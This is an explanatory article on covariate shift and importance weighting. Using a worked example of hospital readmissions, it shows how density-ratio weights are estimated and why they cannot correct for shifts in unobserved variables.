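# Why importance weighting and other covariate-shift adjustments fail when the shift depends on unobserved variables

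## What is covariate shift, and how does importance weighting correct for it?

Covariate shift is a common mismatch in statistics and machine learning between the population an analyst has data from and the one they want an answer about. The two populations contain different mixes of cases, for instance more old people or more blurred photographs in one, but cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both. Importance weighting, the usual correction, gives some of the available cases more weight and others less, so that their mix matches the population of interest. The correction depends on the recorded characteristics capturing every difference between the populations that bears on the outcome, and it can fail badly when an unrecorded variable also differs.

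The source population, with distribution $P$, supplies the labelled data, meaning cases with a recorded outcome. The target population, with distribution $Q$, is the one the analyst wants an answer about. The covariates $X$ are the recorded variables that the adjustment uses, and the outcome $Y$ is the quantity to predict or average. Analysts usually don't know $Y$ in the target. Covariate shift means that $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ differ while $p(y|x)$ and $q(y|x)$ are the same. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives an example from drug discovery. If laboratories pick compounds for screening by their chemical properties alone, the screened compounds differ systematically from the wider range of possible ones.

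Analysts may adjust for covariate shift to estimate a quantity in the target, such as the average outcome or an existing model's error rate, or to train a new model that predicts well there. Both use the same weights, but the weights matter much more for estimating the quantity than for training some kinds of model.

### A forecast for a second hospital

In a constructed example, Hospital A, the source, has readmission records for its patients, half of whom are 65 or over. The readmission rate is 14% for the younger patients and 28% for the older ones, or 21% overall. Hospital B, the target, wants to forecast its own readmission rate. It knows its patients' ages but has no readmission records, and 80% of its patients are 65 or over.

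The importance weight of a case is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $q(x)$ is how common its covariate values $x$ are in the target and $p(x)$ is how common they are in the source.

| Age group | Share at A | Share at B | Weight | Readmission at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 14% |
| 65 or over | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 28% |

Each older patient at A now counts as 1.6 patients and each younger one as 0.4. The adjusted forecast for B is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 14\% + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 28\% = 25.2\%$. An unadjusted forecast would have been 21%, the same as A's rate.

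An analyst can also reach this figure without weighting, by estimating the average outcome at each covariate value in the source and then averaging those estimates over the target's covariates. Lang and colleagues call this a plug-in estimator. Here it gives $0.2 \times 14\% + 0.8 \times 28\%$, again 25.2%. Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods and converge on the right answer if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. All three methods apply A's readmission rate at each age to B.

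### The weighting identity

The general argument holds for any quantity that depends on a case's covariates and outcome. Let $f$ be a prediction model and $\ell(f(x), y)$ its loss, a measure of how far the prediction $f(x)$ lies from the outcome $y$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, go through the derivation line by line. In the present notation it runs:

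$$
\begin{aligned}
E_P[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)] &= \iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p(x)\,p(y|x)\,dy\,dx \\
&= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,q(x)\,p(y|x)\,dy\,dx \\
&= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,q(x)\,q(y|x)\,dy\,dx \\
&= E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line writes out the definition of the weighted average. In the second, $p(x)$ cancels, which requires every covariate value that occurs in the target to also occur in the source (overlap). The result is an average over the target's covariates and the source's outcomes. The third line turns this into an average over the target by replacing $p(y|x)$ with $q(y|x)$, which is justified only by the covariate-shift assumption.

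With $n$ labelled source cases, the analyst estimates the left-hand side by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$. Replacing the loss with $y_i$ gives the average outcome, as in the hospital forecast. To train a model for the target, the analyst chooses the $f$ that minimizes the weighted loss.

### How analysts estimate the weights

With one covariate and two age groups, we can get the weights by counting, but this doesn't work with dozens of covariates because hardly any two cases share the same values. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, warn that estimating $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ separately and dividing tends to perform poorly, because densities are hard to estimate in high dimensions. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

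One of them uses a classifier. The analyst pools $n_P$ source cases with $n_Q$ target cases, discards the outcomes, and trains a model to estimate the probability $g(x)$ that a case with covariates $x$ came from the target. By Bayes' rule, as *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) sets out,

$$
g(x) = \frac{n_Q\,q(x)}{n_Q\,q(x) + n_P\,p(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.
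$$

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 patients from A and 250 from B. Among patients aged 65 or over, 500 come from A and 200 from B, so $g = 2/7$ and the odds are 0.4. Multiplying by $1000/250 = 4$ gives the weight of 1.6. The analyst can leave out this factor for the class sizes if the weights are later rescaled to a fixed sum. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) does this, using logistic regression on the numerical representations that an audio classifier computes from recordings.

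The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than classifying most cases correctly. When a probability is close to one, a small error in it causes a large error in the odds. For example, raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the odds from 49 to 99. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore calls for calibrated classifiers and for keeping fitted probabilities away from zero and one, with any clipping rule fixed beforehand and reported.

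Kernel mean matching dispenses with the classifier. It looks for weights under which the source's covariates have the same averages as the target's. Matching the mean of each covariate is not enough, since many different sets of weights achieve it, and Kimura and Hino note that no finite number of matched moments guarantees the true ratio. The method therefore compares the two samples through a kernel $K$, a function that measures how similar two cases are, and minimises

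$$
\left\| \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i} w_i\,K(x_i,\cdot) - \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{j} K(x'_j,\cdot) \right\|^2,
$$

where the $x_i$ are source cases and the $x'_j$ target cases. With a Gaussian kernel this amounts to aligning all the moments at once. The procedure yields a weight for each source case but no function that gives weights for new ones. That makes the width of the kernel hard to choose, because the analyst cannot test the weights on held-out data. Choosing the width by how well the final model predicts does not help either, as Sugiyama and colleagues point out: a fair test of the final model under covariate shift already needs the weights.

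Their own method, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), fits the ratio as a function. It models $\hat w(x)$ as a sum of basis functions with non-negative coefficients, typically Gaussian bumps centred on target cases, and picks the coefficients that

$$
\text{maximise}\quad \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_j \log \hat w(x'_j) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_i \hat w(x_i) = 1.
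$$

The objective increases with the weights at target cases, and the constraint stops the weights from growing everywhere. The resulting $\hat w$ brings $\hat w(x)\,p(x)$ as close as possible to $q(x)$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In the hospital example, maximising $0.2\log a + 0.8\log b$ subject to $0.5a + 0.5b = 1$ again gives $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.6$. Because $\hat w$ is a function, it can be evaluated on held-out target cases, so the analyst can choose the bump width that scores best on them.

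Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of $\hat w$ instead. The true ratio drops out of that criterion too, leaving $\frac{1}{2}E_P[\hat w(X)^2] - E_Q[\hat w(X)]$, which can be estimated from the two samples. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, show that this criterion, KLIEP and the usual classifier loss belong to one family and differ in which errors they penalise most. Least squares penalises an error of a given size equally at every value of the ratio. The classifier loss puts more weight on errors in small ratios, although large weights have the most influence on an adjusted average.

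None of these procedures uses the outcomes. Sugiyama and colleagues deliberately and rightly leave them out, since the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ does not involve $Y$. The weights would therefore be the same whatever happened to the patients at B.

### From survey sampling to machine learning

The idea is older than machine learning. *A generalization of sampling without replacement from a finite universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) deals with surveys in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. If member $k$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_k$, the paper's estimator of the population total is the sum of $y_k/\pi_k$ over the sample, so a household with a one-in-fifty chance of selection counts as fifty households. Because the survey's designer sets these probabilities and therefore knows them, the estimate is unbiased whatever else influences the outcome,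 provided every member has some chance of selection and those selected respond. When the shift is between two hospitals, nobody has set the probabilities, and the analyst has to infer the weights from whatever covariates were recorded.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) brought the method to predictive modelling and made the connection to sample surveys explicit. Its main result is that the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the best weight in large samples if the model cannot represent the true relation between covariates and outcome. If the model can represent it, leaving the data unweighted is best. With moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two.

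### When the weights change the prediction

The hospital example shows why. Suppose an analyst trains a model by squared error, and the model can give only one readmission probability for all patients. That probability is 21% without weights and 25.2% with them. If the model can instead give each age group its own probability, the results are 14% and 28%, with or without weights. All patients within an age group carry the same weight, and multiplying every term in a group's error by 0.4 or by 1.6 does not change which probability minimizes it.

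The same holds in general. The weighted loss is

$$
E_P[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)] = \int p(x)\,w(x)\,E_P[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x]\,dx,
$$

and a model flexible enough to set $f(x)$ independently at each $x$ can minimise the inner expectation point by point. The weight is a positive constant at each point (or zero, where the target has no cases). For squared error the best prediction is therefore $E_P[Y|X=x]$, the source's own average at $x$, under any weights that depend on $x$ alone. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the equivalent argument for maximum likelihood: at every $x$ the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected loss, so it has the lowest expected loss under any distribution of the covariates. No reweighting by age can move the forecast for B's older patients away from 28%.

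When a model is too restricted to match the true function everywhere, the weights affect where it fits well. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation is accurate only in some range of $x$, and weighting moves that range to where the target's cases are. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a family that runs from linear models to very flexible ones. As the data grow, the fit converges to the family's best approximation of the true function, where "best" depends on the weights. If the family contains the true function, the fit converges to it under any weighting.

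Real data show the same pattern. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) predicted smoking status for participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people and tested them on 9,000 with a different age distribution. Reweighting improved the predictions of a linear model but worsened those of gradient boosting, a much more flexible method. The researchers' explanation is that the flexible model had already captured the relation at all ages, so the weights only added noise.

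Weighting adds that noise in any finite sample because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. By a standard approximation (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), 1,000 weighted patients at A give about as much precision as 735 unweighted ones, and the loss can be far greater with more covariates. Kimura and Hino describe two common remedies. One raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The other replaces $p(x)$ in the denominator with a mixture of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, which caps the weights. Both make the estimate more stable but add some bias. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the weights rescaled to average one, the forecast for B would be 23.3%, between the unadjusted 21% and the fully adjusted 25.2%. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by an information criterion or weighted cross-validation, but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*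 (2026) objects that the final predictions then ignore the uncertainty in that choice.

Evaluation needs weights even when the model is perfect, because an error rate is an average over a population and changes with the mix of cases. The model that predicts 14% and 28% has an expected squared error of 0.120 for younger patients and 0.202 for older ones, which averages 0.161 at A. With B's ages the average is 0.185, and weighting A's records by 0.4 and 1.6 recovers that figure. Sugiyama and colleagues also cite the need for weighted evaluation in response to the suggestion that a sufficiently complex model makes weighting unnecessary. Very complex models have high variance, so in practice somebody must choose how complex the model should be. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out source data, gives a biased estimate of target error unless it also uses the weights.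 Weighted cross-validation removes nearly all of this bias if the weights are exact and the covariate-shift assumption holds. In experiments that Kimura and Hino cite, however, various weighted estimates of the error were consistently too low.

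## What must be true for the adjustment to work?

The weighting identity holds under two conditions, overlap and the covariate-shift assumption. If $S$ records which population a case belongs to, they are

$$
p(x) > 0 \ \text{ wherever } \ q(x) > 0, \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \perp S \mid X .
$$

The symbol $\perp$ means independence: in the hospital example, once we know a patient's age, learning which hospital treated them does not change our estimate of their readmission risk. Patients of the same age can still have very different risks, as long as the mix of risks at that age is the same at A and B. An analyst can check overlap because both hospitals record ages, but the independence condition is harder to check because it concerns B's readmissions, which are unknown.

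### How other fields state the condition

Suppose we put the patients of both hospitals into one table, with the readmission column blank for everyone at B. Statisticians say that values are missing at random if, given the recorded values, the chance that an entry is missing does not depend on the missing value. When $Y$ is the only incomplete column, this is the same as $Y \perp S \mid X$. The name is misleading, since the blanks here are all at one hospital. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) proves that under this assumption and overlap, filling in each incomplete column of a table is a covariate-shift problem. The weights are calculated by comparing rows where the entry is missing with rows where it is present. In the paper's simulations, weighting reduced the typical error by 3% on average compared with the same models without weights.

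Machine-learning researchers also describe the problem as sample selection, in which the source is a selected part of the target. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes selection that depends on neither $X$ nor $Y$, on $X$ alone, on $Y$ alone, or on both. She proves that if selection depends on $X$ alone and every $x$ has some chance of selection, weighting each selected case by $P(\text{selected})/P(\text{selected}\mid x)$ recovers the average loss in the full population. She tested this on records of charity donations, which averaged 15.62, by selecting low-income donors with probability 0.3 and high-income donors with probability 0.9. Over 1,000 repetitions, the unweighted averages were consistently too high, while the weighted ones centred on 15.62. The test met the condition by design, because only income affected selection.

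If selection depends on both $X$ and $Y$, Zadrozny argues that the analyst cannot learn how $Y$ depends on $X$ without also having data on the variables that control selection, for both selected and unselected cases. She advises including in $X$ every variable that affects selection, even those with no direct effect on $Y$. That is safe for this condition but stricter than necessary, because omitting a variable that affects selection but is unrelated to $Y$ given the other covariates does no harm and improves overlap.

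Economists met the harder case early, in studies of wages. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, considers women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who work. Let the wage be $X^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, and suppose that a woman works if $X^\top\gamma + \nu > 0$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ stand for everything unrecorded. If $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ are jointly normal with covariance $\sigma$, and $\nu$ has variance one, then

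$$
E[Y \mid X, \text{working}] = X^\top\beta + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(X^\top\gamma)}{\Phi(X^\top\gamma)},
$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The last term is the bias. It is about $0.80\,\sigma$ for women with a 50% chance of working and $0.20\,\sigma$ for those with a 90% chance. If $\sigma = 0$, what is unrecorded about wages is unrelated to what is unrecorded about working, and the bias disappears. Otherwise no reweighting by $X$ removes it, since everyone with a given $X$ has the same weight. Heckman instead estimates the ratio $\phi/\Phi$ from data on who works and adds it to the wage regression as another variable. This does away with the need for $\sigma = 0$, but his estimator requires the normal distribution to be right.

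### Four causal graphs

Causal graphs help an analyst decide which variables the adjustment needs. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) introduces selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes that mark where two populations may differ. These nodes represent the unobserved factors that cause the differences (*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, 2013). An analyst who leaves a node off a variable assumes that the mechanism behind that variable is the same in both populations (*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, 2019).

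The adjustment works if the covariates block every path between the selection nodes and the outcome. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path if the arrows run through the variable ($S \to X \to Y$) or both point away from it ($S \leftarrow X \to Y$). If both arrows point into it ($S \to X \leftarrow Y$), the variable is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path. More than one set of covariates may block every path, as *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) notes, so an analyst who cannot record one set may be able to record another. That paper covers treatment effects, but the same approach works for a prediction $p(y|x)$.

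In the table below, $S$ stands for whatever makes the two populations differ.

| What happens | Graph | Is $p(y\mid x)$ the same? | What is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ affects $X$ only | $S \to U \to X \to Y$ | Yes | $Y$ given $X$ |
| $U$ affects $Y$ only | $S \to U \to Y \leftarrow X$ | No | $X$ |
| $U$ affects both | $S \to U$, $U \to X$, $U \to Y$, $X \to Y$ | No | $X$ and $Y$ given $U$ |
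| Selection depends on $Y$ | $X \to Y \to S$ | No | $X$ given $Y$ |

A retirement complex near hospital B is an example of a $U$ that affects only $X$. It makes B's patients older, but a 70-year-old has the same risk at either hospital. The analyst can adjust for age without knowing that the complex exists.

A shortage of home nurses around B would increase readmissions without changing the age mix. If nothing else differed between the hospitals, the weights would all equal one, and the adjusted forecast would be the same as the unadjusted one.

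Poverty may make B's patients younger, because fewer people in the area live to old age, and may also raise the risk of readmission at every age. Weighting by age corrects for the younger patients but not for the higher risk. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that in this case the distributions of $X$, of $Y$, of $X$ given $Y$ and of $Y$ given $X$ can all change at once. Only the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ given $U$ stays the same, and an analyst without data on $U$ cannot use it directly.

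Record-keeping can cause selection on the outcome. Suppose A's database contains every readmitted patient but only half of those who were not readmitted. The recorded readmission rate is then $14/(14+43) = 24.6\%$ for younger patients and $28/(28+36) = 43.8\%$ for older ones. Weighting these rates by B's ages gives a forecast of 39.9% instead of 25.2%. If the analyst knows that half of the patients who were not readmitted are missing, they can correct the forecast by counting each recorded patient in that group twice.

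A different correction is available when the distribution of $X$ given $Y$ is the same in both populations, for example when a disease causes the same symptoms everywhere but is more common in one place. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey describes how to keep the source's $p(x|y)$ and replace the source's outcome rate with the target's in Bayes' rule. If the target's outcome rate is unknown, the target's covariates provide evidence about it. Importance weighting by $X$ gives the wrong answer here, so the causal direction between $X$ and $Y$ matters even when no unobserved variable affects both.

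### When an unobserved variable is harmless

Plenty of unrecorded variables differ between any two hospitals, and most of them do no damage. To see which ones matter, we can split the source's outcome distribution by $U$:

$$
p(y|x) = \int p(y|x,u)\,p(u|x)\,du .
$$

The target's distribution has the same form with $q$ in place of $p$. Suppose that $p(y|x,u) = q(y|x,u)$, so that patients with the same age and the same $u$ have the same risk at both hospitals. Then $p(y|x)$ and $q(y|x)$ are equal if either of the following holds:

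- $Y$ does not depend on $U$ once we know $X$. For example, grey hair is more common at B and goes along with readmission, but only because older people have more of it.
- The distribution of $U$ given $X$ is the same in both populations.

For an example of a variable that affects the outcome but has the same distribution given age, let $U$ be whether a patient lives alone:

| Age group | Share living alone | Readmission if alone | Readmission if not | Readmission overall |
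|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| 65 or over | 40% | 40% | 20% | 28% |

If these figures hold at both hospitals, 30% of A's patients live alone and 36% of B's do, because B's patients are older. The distribution of $U$ has shifted, and $U$ has a large effect on readmission, but the age-adjusted forecast of 25.2% is still exactly right. It would be wrong if older patients at B were more likely to live alone than older patients at A, as the next section shows.

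### Other methods need the same condition

The usual alternatives to importance weighting also need $Y \perp S \mid X$. Outcome regression, the plug-in estimator described earlier, applies A's readmission rates to B's patients. Entropy balancing chooses weights for the source cases, keeping them as even as possible while making the weighted averages of the covariates match the target's. With one yes-or-no covariate, as in the hospital example, it gives the same weights as importance weighting, 0.4 and 1.6. It balances an unrecorded variable only to the extent that the recorded ones predict it.

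Weighted conformal prediction produces an interval for each case instead of a single forecast. It weights a model's errors on held-out source cases by their importance weights and makes the intervals wide enough to cover, say, 90% of outcomes. The 90% guarantee applies to the target if errors at each $x$ have the same distribution there as in the source. If they don't, coverage can fall below 90% however many source cases the analyst has.

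Doubly robust estimation has the most reassuring name of these methods. With an outcome model $\hat m$ and estimated weights $\hat w$, it computes

$$
\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_j \hat m(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr).
$$

The left-hand sum is the outcome-regression forecast, and the right-hand sum corrects it using the model's errors in the source. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 20% for everyone, but the weights are right. The estimate is $20\% + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times (14\% - 20\%) + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times (28\% - 20\%) = 25.2\%$. If instead the model is right but the weights are wrongly all set to one, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 25.2%.

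In both cases the estimator converges to $E_Q\bigl[E_P[Y|X]\bigr]$, the source's average outcome at each $x$, averaged over the target's distribution of $x$. A doubly robust estimator has two ways to reach this quantity, but both use A's outcomes, and neither the model nor the weights include the missing variable. If B's actual rate is 30%, the estimator still converges to 25.2%, even with a perfect model and weights.

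### Matching learned representations

Deep-learning methods often replace $X$ with a learned representation $Z = \varphi(X)$, a list of numbers that a network computes from the input. Some train the network so that $Z$ has the same distribution in source and target. The aim is for a predictor fitted to $Z$ in the source to work in the target. Matching the distributions makes the importance weights for $Z$ equal to one, but the distribution of $Y$ given $Z$ can still differ between the two populations.

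Matching the distribution of a representation $z$ across two populations can prevent $z$ from having the same relation to the outcome in both. The target's outcome distribution is $q(y) = \int q(y|z)\,q(z)\,dz$, so if $q(z) = p(z)$ and $q(y|z) = p(y|z)$, then $q(y) = p(y)$. When the two populations have different outcome rates, a perfectly matched representation must therefore have a different relation to the outcome in each. The simplest such representation gives every patient the same value. A and B then match exactly, and the best predictor from A forecasts 21% for everyone at B, where the rate is 25.2% if risk by age is the same. Under that assumption, age alone had the same relation to the outcome in both populations, and the matched representation does not.

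Reddy and colleagues also argue that methods that remove information about the population from the representation can make predictions worse. Other methods try to match the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ across the two populations. Success would make $Y$ given $Z$ the same in both, but the target has no recorded outcomes to match, so these methods have to use the model's own predictions, which it learned from the source.

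### Problems that more data can ease

Importance weighting has several other problems that are easy to confuse with a failure of the independence condition but have different remedies.

Extreme weights add noise, but more source data reduces it. Analysts can also limit the weights, as Shannon and colleagues do by clipping them at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Misestimated weights bias the estimate, but the analyst can improve them with a better-calibrated classifier or more unlabelled cases. A good outcome model also protects a doubly robust estimate against errors in the weights.

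**Poor overlap** is harder to deal with. Collecting more records helps if patients over 90 are rare at A, but if A never admits them, the analyst must find another source, leave them out of the forecast, or use a model to extrapolate from younger patients.

None of these remedies helps if the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ differs between A and B. With patients at A split evenly by age, the forecast for B has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 patients and about 0.16 for 100,000. More data brings the estimate closer to 25.2%, whatever B's real rate is, so a narrow confidence interval is no evidence that $Y$ given $X$ is the same at both.

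### Do rich inputs already contain the missing variable?

The hospital example uses only age, but modern models use far richer inputs, which may reveal $U$. A doctor's notes may mention that a patient lives alone, and a photograph may show details that a table of measurements omits. If $X$ determines $U$ by the same rule in both populations, the distribution of $U$ given $X$ cannot shift. Storkey makes a similar observation about data from several unrecorded sources whose proportions change, which he suspects is the most common kind of dataset shift. The more easily the covariates distinguish the sources, the less the change in proportions matters.

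This is a good argument for recording more covariates, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding them makes overlap less plausible, even as it makes the independence condition more plausible. The paper compares treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to a source and a target. Let $g(x)$ again be the probability that a case with covariates $x$ comes from the target. Many estimators need strict overlap, $\eta \le g(x) \le 1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. With equal numbers from each population, $\eta = 0.1$ keeps every weight between $1/9$ and 9.

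Strict overlap limits how different the populations can be. With $\eta = 0.1$, no classifier can tell source cases from target cases with more than 90% accuracy. If there are $d$ uncorrelated covariates, each with a standard deviation of one, the bound that D'Amour and colleagues derive becomes

$$
\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl|\mu_P^{(k)} - \mu_Q^{(k)}\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{2.67}{\sqrt d},
$$

where $\mu_P^{(k)}$ and $\mu_Q^{(k)}$ are the averages of covariate $k$ in the two populations. For 100 covariates, the average difference can be at most 0.27 standard deviations. For 10,000 it can be at most 0.027, so the populations would have to be almost identical on most of them. Strongly correlated covariates allow larger differences.

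Text and images often fail this test. A classifier can recognise a hospital from its letterhead, its abbreviations or the make of its scanner. If it is 99% accurate, dropping the cases with $g(x)$ outside the range 0.1 to 0.9 leaves at most 10% of the pooled data. The estimate then applies to a different population from the one the analyst asked about.

Rich inputs don't always destroy overlap. If the hospitals differ only in how many patients live alone, further detail about the patients cannot identify the hospital more reliably than living alone does. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest removing information from the covariates instead of removing cases. Letterheads help to identify the hospital but have no bearing on readmission, so an analyst can safely discard them. A local abbreviation might be just as irrelevant, or it might be the only evidence of how a ward treats its patients. Even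 with rich inputs, the analyst needs some knowledge of the causes to decide which details to discard.

### How an added covariate can introduce bias

Adding covariates can also break the independence condition. Suppose again that living alone follows the table above at both hospitals, so that adjusting only for age gives the right answer. Hospital A sends a nurse to visit every patient who lives alone and nobody else. Hospital B sends a nurse to every patient. For simplicity, assume that the visits don't affect readmission.

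An analyst notices that visits predict readmission at A and adds them to the covariates. At A, the visited patients all live alone, and 30% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones are readmitted. All of B's patients receive visits, so the adjusted forecast is $0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 38\%$. The true rate is still 25.2%. The weights are exact, and overlap holds because A has visited patients in both age groups.

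The visit is a collider because both the hospital's policy and living alone affect it. The graph therefore contains the path $S \to \text{visit} \leftarrow U \to Y$, which is blocked unless the analyst conditions on the visit. A visit at A implies that the patient lives alone, but a visit at B does not. So although the distribution of living alone given age is the same at both hospitals, the distribution given age and visits differs.

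The outcome can also cause some of the covariates. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which some features affect $Y$ in the same way everywhere, while $Y$ affects other features in a way that varies between populations. In the paper's medical example, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer equally at every hospital. An analyst could add a feature that results from the cancer, such as a billing code that hospitals use differently. The code might improve predictions at the source hospital, but the relation between $Y$ and the full set of covariates would then differ between hospitals.

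The nurse's visit came before any readmission, so leaving out everything that happens after the outcome does not solve the problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a related exception to the rule that more covariates make the independence condition more plausible. In M-bias, named after the shape of its graph, a covariate has two unobserved causes. One also affects which population a case belongs to, and the other also affects the outcome. Neither cause biases the estimate unless the analyst adjusts for the covariate.

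## Why does a shift in an unobserved variable defeat the adjustment?

Age adjustment gives Hospital B the wrong forecast if living alone raises the risk of readmission and B's patients are more likely to live alone than A's patients of the same age. To see how large the error can be, suppose that 20% of patients live alone at A and 60% at B, in both age groups, and that neither hospital records who lives alone. These figures replace those in the previous section, where the share living alone at each age was the same at both hospitals.

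| Patients | Readmission at A and B | Share of A's patients | Share of B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, with others | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Under 65, alone | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| 65 or over, with others | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 65 or over, alone | 60% | 10% | 48% |

A's records are the same as before. The readmission rate is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 14\%$ for younger patients and $0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 28\%$ for older ones. The analyst therefore calculates the same age weights and again forecasts 25.2% for B. But B's actual rate is

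$$
0.08 \times 10\% + 0.12 \times 30\% + 0.32 \times 20\% + 0.48 \times 60\% = 39.6\%.
$$

The unadjusted forecast of 21% is 18.6 percentage points too low. Adjusting for age removes 4.2 of those points and leaves 14.4.

### Where the error comes from

Assume, as before, that $p(y|x,u) = q(y|x,u)$. If we split each hospital's outcome distribution by $U$ and subtract one from the other, we get

$$
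q(y|x) - p(y|x) = \sum_u p(y|x,u)\,\bigl[q(u|x) - p(u|x)\bigr].
$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the two populations in how common each value of $U$ is among cases with the same $x$. For older patients the formula gives $20\% \times (0.4 - 0.8) + 60\% \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 16$ percentage points, and for younger patients it gives 8. Averaged over B's ages, that is $0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 16 = 14.4$ points, which is all of the remaining error.

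Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the square of this error, also with two hospitals in mind, and point out that it remains however much data the analyst has. They add that it is non-zero whenever the distributions of $X$ and $U$ have both shifted, which is slightly too strong because the terms can cancel if $U$ has three or more values. For example, patients might have full, partial or no support at home, with risks of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the shares of patients with full support and with no support are both higher at B than at A, by the same amount, the average risk is the same at both hospitals. This is unlikely to happen in every age group.

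When the average outcome is linear in $U$, the error at each $x$ is a simple product. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, derive it for clinical trials whose results somebody wants to apply to other patients. In the present notation it is

$$
E_Q[Y|x] - E_P[Y|x] = \beta(x)\,\bigl(E_Q[U|x] - E_P[U|x]\bigr),
$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the effect on the average outcome of raising $U$ by one unit. A yes-or-no variable always fits this form. Living alone raises an older patient's risk by 40 points and is 40 points more common at B, so the error is $40 \times 0.4 = 16$ points. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) calls the corresponding factors for a treatment effect moderation strength and moderator imbalance. A variable with a modest effect can therefore do as much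 damage as a powerful one if its distribution differs enough.

Bias comes from the imbalance that remains after the analyst adjusts for the recorded covariates. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) gives the example of a poll weighted on age and education but not political interest. The bias comes only from the part of political interest that age and education do not linearly explain.

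Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, makes a similar point about an American job-training programme tested at 16 sites in the late 1980s. Huang weights the estimated effect on women's earnings at one site, Omaha, to represent the other 15. Weighting by education, previous earnings and several other covariates raises the estimate from about \$1,100 to \$1,360. The weights omit motivation, which the original study named as a possible confounder. This omission does little harm if women with the same education and earnings history are about equally motivated at Omaha and the other sites.

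The derivation does not cover every reason why $Y$ given $X$ might differ. Asiaee and colleagues mention treatments that doctors deliver differently in routine care than in a trial, and outcomes that depend on how many other people in the community receive the treatment. Similarly, hospital B might discharge everyone a day earlier than hospital A does. Even if we treated the discharge policy as another variable and recorded it completely, the analyst could not correct for it by weighting, because no patient at A would have B's value.

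### Why weights based on age cannot help

Take 1,000 patients at A, of whom 500 are 65 or over. Of these older patients, 100 live alone and 400 live with others. After weighting by 1.6, they count as 160 and 640 patients, so the share living alone is still 20%. Any other weight for the age group would leave it at 20% too.

Importance weighting by $X$ turns the source's joint distribution of $X$ and $U$ into $q(x)\,p(u|x)$, while the target's is $q(x)\,q(u|x)$. The weighted ages therefore match B's, but the mix of living arrangements at each age is still A's.

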